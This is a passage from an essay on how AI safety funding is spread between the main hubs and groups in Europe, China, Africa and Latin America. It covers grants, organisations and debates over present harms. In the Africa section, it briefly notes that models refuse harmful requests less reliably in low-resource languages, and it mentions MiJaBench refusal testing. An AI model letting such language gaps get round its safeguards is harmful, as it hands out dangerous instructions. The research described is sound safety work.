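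If hub researchers are worth two or three times as much as researchers elsewhere, it is probably because they were better to begin with, or because being near a lab gives their work an influence that counts of patents and papers don't measure. The second explanation is plausible, since one researcher who persuades a frontier lab to change how it tests its models could be worth more than a dozen who publish good papers that nobody at the lab reads. But this applies to some kinds of work much more than others, and a theorist may gain little from living near a lab.

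The break-even calculations also apply only if money is the scarce resource. There are so few grantmakers that funders may be shorter of time than of money. If every researcher needs the same amount of a mentor's time and there is money for all of them, the mentor should choose whoever will do the best work, regardless of salary. In that case, lower cost is a weak argument for funding people outside the hubs, and a stronger one is that the field is missing good researchers it could have recruited.

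### People who cannot move

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes shared offices in cities that have many technology workers but no AI safety hub. The offices would house new organisations, independent researchers and remote staff, and give local and university groups somewhere to meet.

It mainly concerns people in the middle of their careers. Many AI safety jobs require or strongly favour moving to a hub, which is much easier for a recent graduate than for someone with a settled life elsewhere. Moving can mean that a partner gives up a job, children change schools and ageing parents are farther away, and a higher salary may not make up for this. Senior engineers and managers are more likely to have these ties, and they are also the people who could supervise others. Requiring everyone to relocate may therefore worsen the shortage of supervision that defenders complain about. Potential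 founders face the same problem, since they need colleagues who take their idea seriously before there is an organisation to join.

The proposal also argues that a crowded field is prone to groupthink, because when most people in it know each other, they may settle on the same few ideas and stop looking for new ones. The British and Bay Area communities already have different priorities, and the proposal says the resulting debate has improved the work of both. This is plausible, but distance may not be enough to make people think differently. Members of a new office in Denver who read the same forums and apply to the same few funders as people in Berkeley could easily end up with the same views.

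The proposal lists four objections to its own idea:

- Setting up a hub well takes a lot of time from people who could be doing other valuable work.
- A movement is hard to grow without an office, but an office is hard to justify before there are people to use it.
- Hubs are expensive, although the proposal says that AI safety isn't generally short of money.
- Concentration may be so valuable that drawing people away from the Bay, Washington or London does more harm than good, even if it helps those who can't move.

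The second objection is partly about timing. One reader suggested that Boston should have had a hub long ago, while Seattle should get one once more people there are involved. Waiting for a community to form lowers the risk of paying for empty desks, but it favours cities that already have some AI safety work. The proposal's examples of neglected cities are all in the United States and Canada, where many residents could at least look for work in an existing hub without moving abroad.

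Whether the fourth objection holds depends on who uses the new office. If an engineer in Dallas would never have left, the field gains by giving her a desk there, even if she would have been more productive in Berkeley. But if she would otherwise have moved to Berkeley, she loses whatever productivity the move would have added. A funder could get a rough idea of the balance by asking desk applicants whether they have turned down a job in a hub or would take one.

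## What can groups in other regions do, and how have funded ones fared?

Critics of the hubs often argue both that good researchers live everywhere and that some safety work has to happen in particular places because it depends on a government's trust, a local language or contact with Chinese researchers. These claims call for different grants. Coefficient gave $1m for Maksym Andriushchenko's research on AI agents in Tübingen, Germany, according to the ELLIS Institute's *Coefficient Giving*. That grant fits the first claim, because he could have studied the same agents in Berkeley.

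The argument from local knowledge is potentially stronger, because the productivity of hub researchers doesn't matter if nobody in a hub can do the work. But people can bring local knowledge with them to a hub. A Brazilian living in London can test a chatbot in Portuguese, though she would find it harder to observe how nurses in Recife use it or to become someone officials in Brasília call for advice.

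### Continental Europe

The main argument for funding groups in continental Europe is that the European Union regulates AI from Brussels. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from makers of general-purpose models, have the models evaluated, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. American labs that sell in Europe have to comply. Someone has to press the Commission to use these powers, and people who know European politics are better placed to do it than people in California.

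EffiSciences, a French nonprofit, founded the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in Paris in May 2024. In an early plan on Manifund, CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for 12 months, including $212,000 for the equivalent of six full-time staff. It had already raised $150,000 from donors it did not name.

CeSIA has produced a lot for a group of its size. When it announced its launch, it was teaching accredited courses at the École normale supérieure, and its ML4Good bootcamps had run about a dozen times around the world. It later started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal for international limits on AI that 12 Nobel laureates signed. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* describes an open letter of July 2026 asking the European Commission to apply the AI Act. Six other European organisations signed the letter, as did Bengio and one of the members who steered the Act through the European Parliament.

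The effects of this work are harder to establish. CeSIA reports in *How to prevent AI's 2008 moment* that its contributions are in the EU's Code of Practice, which sets out how AI companies can comply with the Act, but many other groups also commented on the drafts. CeSIA also sought $150,000 on Manifund for a diplomatic campaign in early 2026 to secure a UN General Assembly resolution on red lines that September. It is unclear whether CeSIA got the money or the resolution.

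The claims about careers need similar caution. CeSIA's director, Segerie, writes in *CV Segerie 2026* that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety through CeSIA and ML4Good, and that alumni now work at places including the EU's AI Office. In 2024 the group had counted just over 30. Some of the increase probably comes from bootcamps that others ran abroad, and some of these people might have changed careers anyway.

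Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on Manifund whether a group as small as CeSIA would spread itself too thin by combining advocacy, research and teaching. CeSIA replied that the activities supported each other, and that its tests of AI safeguards, for example, had helped it meet public institutions that wanted technical help. A group in London could build the same tests, but would probably have more trouble using them to form a relationship with a French ministry.

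Other groups on the continent have raised similar sums. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $311,000 for SaferAI in Paris and $400,000 for the Simon Institute in Geneva, which works on international governance, but nothing for CeSIA. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) consulted researchers and funders in ten countries and concluded that funding for research into possible misuse of AI falls short of the need. This conclusion is unsurprising, since CeSIA, which raises money for AI safety, helped run the consultation.

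### Asia

Defenders of today's funding argue that money should follow the labs. The United States and China dominate AI development, so if being close to labs justifies paying San Francisco rents, it should also justify supporting people in Beijing. Few safety researchers in Berkeley or London can read a Chinese regulator's draft rules, and fewer know the people who wrote them.

In 2026, Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, published a report on the state of AI safety in China and ran a platform that monitors the risks of frontier models. Its May assessment, described in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, its risk scores had risen severalfold. Concordia AI also held a forum in Shanghai where Bengio spoke alongside the Chinese scholars Zhou Bowen and Xue Lan, and the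 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists one of its staff as a contributor.

Concordia does not appear to publish who funds it or how much they give. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes $719,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab but nothing for Concordia. A critic might see this as a preference for studying China from England, though Concordia may not have applied, and a Beijing group that took American money could lose some of the trust that makes it useful.

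Its reports and meetings show that it has access, but not whether any Chinese lab has trained or released a model differently because of its work. Many groups in Berkeley would also struggle to show that their work had changed how a lab trained or released its models.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub in 2025, of which $36,000 depended on the hub finding matching donations. The hub's results are not known.

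### Africa

An AI safety organiser in Ibadan, Nigeria, builds language tools for speakers of Yoruba, Hausa and Pidgin English. The organiser argues that companies train models mostly on Western texts and Western annotators' judgments. In the organiser's experience, the models are often wrong about how West Africans express mental distress. The organiser also works with the UN's telecommunications agency, and says African delegations arrive at AI negotiations with few technical staff and almost no exposure to safety research.

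Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said at a meeting in February 2026 that an AI system could miss an emergency because the local phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water" (Digital Watch, *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*, 2026). Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages, and Masakhane, a project that builds language tools for the continent, is working on 50 of them.

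A defender could reply that this is a translation error, which any company selling medical software should fix, and no reason to redirect money meant for reducing catastrophic risks. That is fair for this example, but language gaps matter more to safety funders when they let people get around a model's safeguards. Researchers have repeatedly found that models refuse harmful requests less reliably in languages with little training data, and that fixes made in English often fail to carry over. Someone anywhere in the world could use such a gap to get dangerous instructions.

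The ILINA Program in Nairobi works on Africa's role in the safety of frontier AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $369,000 for it in 2025, about 1% of the round, and had awarded $210,000 before the final decisions. Of the total, $203,000 came from evaluators in the main track and $79,000 from those in a separate fairness track, so ILINA did not depend on money set aside for fairness. The fund named a Californian charity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, to receive the money on ILINA's behalf.

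It is not known what ILINA has done with the money. The Nigerian organiser wrote that the people working on AI safety in Africa could be counted on two hands. When a reader replied with a list of African groups that included ILINA, the organiser agreed that more was going on than outsiders could see. If the organiser, who works in Ibadan, had missed some of this work, a grantmaker in San Francisco could easily miss more.

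### Latin America

In 2026, a Brazilian researcher mapped Latin American AI safety work and found that the region's AI laws and bills mostly copy the European Union's approach to harms from systems already in use. None sets a threshold for computing power or deals with loss of control over AI, and no government in the region runs an AI safety institute. The researcher wants local experts to help governments fill these gaps.

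The objection about influence is strongest here. Latin American countries mostly use AI built by companies elsewhere, and the researcher accepts that the region has little say over how those companies behave. Even the EU, with a much larger market, has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. A reader who advises people starting careers in Chile agreed that the debate there lacked focus, and thought most of the best opportunities were in the United States, China, Britain or the EU.

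This objection applies less to testing in local languages, because a lab can use the results wherever they come from. Researchers at the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil, which has no dedicated safety lab, built MiJaBench, a set of harmful requests in English and Portuguese aimed at different minority groups. They found that how often a model refused could change sharply depending on which group the request targeted.

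The best-documented grant is the $390,155 that Open Philanthropy recommended, before it changed its name in 2025, for a research programme on catastrophic AI risks at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México. The programme appears to be the AI Futures Fellowship, which has since closed. It is not known why it closed or what its fellows went on to do. The grant was about half of the roughly $800,000 that the mapper estimates the funder has spent on building up AI safety in the region. Open Philanthropy also recommended $212,510 over two years for a website on AI risks run by the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language group based in Spain.

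The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with about 200 members, is the region's largest surviving community. It runs courses and a six-month research scholarship, and its members have published work on monitoring how models reason and on using debate between AIs to supervise them. Much of this came out of short research competitions and relied on volunteers. Members have shown they can do the work, but without permanent jobs they struggle to develop a weekend project into longer-term research. Many of the region's best-known researchers already work at institutions in Britain and the United States.

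### From experiments to caution

In 2023 a Brazilian organiser described how field-building (the courses, fellowships and local groups that bring people into AI safety) had changed in low- and middle-income countries that previously had almost no AI safety work. The organiser had worked on Condor Camp, which looked for promising Brazilian university students, and had talked to dozens of people running similar projects.

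Until the crypto exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, money was fairly easy to get. Organisers tried many small projects, partly to find talented people and partly to learn what worked. The risks seemed low, since few of these countries had any obvious way to affect advanced AI. The collapse eliminated a good deal of funding, and the remaining funders became slower and more careful.

The organiser thought that experimental projects suffered most. Some people could not wait for funding to resume because they were helping to support their families or felt they had few chances at a career. Some grants arrived months later, after the people they were meant for had moved on. In Brazil, India and Mexico, professors and other experts were also warning newcomers that the field resembled a doomsday cult.

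After March 2023, with ChatGPT in the news, AI risk became much easier to discuss. Funding began to return, but only for projects that met a higher standard. The organiser concluded that newcomers should start with modest teaching projects, ask experienced people for criticism early, and approach senior officials only once they had a track record.

The main reason was that a bad first meeting could make officials unwilling to meet anyone who came later. Many groups were now competing to advise officials on AI, so they could quickly settle on another. Field-building could also backfire. The organiser had met people who became convinced of the risks, went abroad on fellowships and then helped labs make AI more capable. And the most talented people might have found opportunities abroad without any local programme.

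This advice is awkward for critics who want funders to pay for policy work in new countries, because it would have groups run smaller projects and get experienced people's approval before meeting a minister. The organiser was less sure of the advice than of the history, and thought it might be better to move faster while governments were paying attention. Condor Camp has since closed. The lesson about timing is probably more useful to funders. Where people have little to fall back on, a small grant that lasts three years may achieve more than a larger one that ends after one year.

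### The dispute over present harms

Some critics in these regions argue that talk of human extinction takes money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, through surveillance, biased decisions or lost work. Funding the same work in more places, such as a fellowship on AI takeover in São Paulo, would not answer their criticism.

In July 2026 two coalitions, of 45 and 26 civil society organisations, addressed a joint statement to a UN meeting on AI. According to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*, they said AI was consolidating "neocolonial structures of development" and objected to the dominance of a few American and Chinese companies. Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026) reports that they want an approach led by the global South that serves development, human rights and the environment.

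Some of the requests would worry AI safety funders. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for a global fund to build computing capacity in poorer countries. The former Condor Camp organiser had warned that efforts to help countries catch up could speed up the race to build AI. But a government that has to rent all its computing power from abroad would be more independent if it had some of its own.

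Work on present harms already has its own funders. The European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025* describes support for 60 organisations and 14 fellows in 27 countries, with money from 17 funding partners.

According to the Latin American map, the two sides share at least one concern, which is that people could gradually lose control of their economies and governments as AI makes their participation unnecessary, without any sudden takeover. Latin Americans have long had similar worries about dependence on foreign powers. This shared concern could support some joint research, but it would not settle how to divide a budget between preventing extinction and, say, challenging a police force's use of face recognition.

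The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which launched in Delhi in February 2026, leans towards present harms. Its founders include Digital Futures Lab in India, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and ITS Rio in Brazil. Digital Watch lists five planned projects:

- tests of how well AI works in different languages
- a classification of harms related to gender
- guidance for governments that buy AI
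- better methods of evaluation, applied to effects on jobs
- a study of AI in health information systems

The network may have a way to reach the labs. An Indian official said at the launch that leading AI companies had just agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests in more languages. The official hoped the network would help carry out those commitments. But Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant pointed out at the same event that companies face no penalty for being unsafe.

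It is unclear who pays for the network. One founding partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, lists Google, Meta and the Gates Foundation among its own research partners. In May, Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #32* announced that the network would produce a Global South AI Safety Report. The results of the five projects are not yet known.

### New calls for work elsewhere

In 2026, Astralis and Macroscopic opened a call for work on "middle powers", countries that matter to AI without leading it. This is the clearest attempt by AI safety funders to look beyond the United States. According to the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, the funders expect to give about $10m, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2m. The call is open to anyone who fits its terms, although Astralis normally takes no unsolicited requests. Julian Hazell, a former Coefficient grantmaker, helped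 draft the call.

The call offers the best answer to the objection about influence. A country without a frontier lab may still make equipment that the labs need, test their models independently, or help check that rivals are keeping an agreement. Singapore, for example, brought researchers from the United States and China together to agree on priorities for AI safety research.

These advantages belong mostly to rich countries. The funders name ten countries they have in mind, including France, Japan and South Korea, but none in Africa or Latin America. The list, which they say isn't fixed, also includes Britain, so some of the money could go to London.

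The whole call is worth about 1% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026, and 2.4% of what it gave in 2025. It is still large for the regions critics speak for. A single $2m grant would be more than twice the mapper's estimate of Coefficient's total spending on building up AI safety in Latin America. Applications closed on 23 October, and the funders promised final decisions within eight weeks, by 18 December. They do not appear to have announced any awards yet.

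The Foresight Institute, a Californian nonprofit, has opened a hub in Berlin to match its one in San Francisco. Through its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, it offers office space, computing power and grants that are usually between $30,000 and $100,000. In an earlier funding call, the institute put total funding for both cities at about $3m a year, some of which goes to biotechnology and nanotechnology.

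The Foresight Institute's Berlin hub helps researchers who can get there more easily than to California, but someone in Nairobi would still have to travel, since Foresight considers requests for money alone only in exceptional cases. The institute says it would also like to help others set up independent hubs elsewhere. Its latest call closed on 31 October 2026, and reviews take about three months, so the first awards are due around the end of January 2027.
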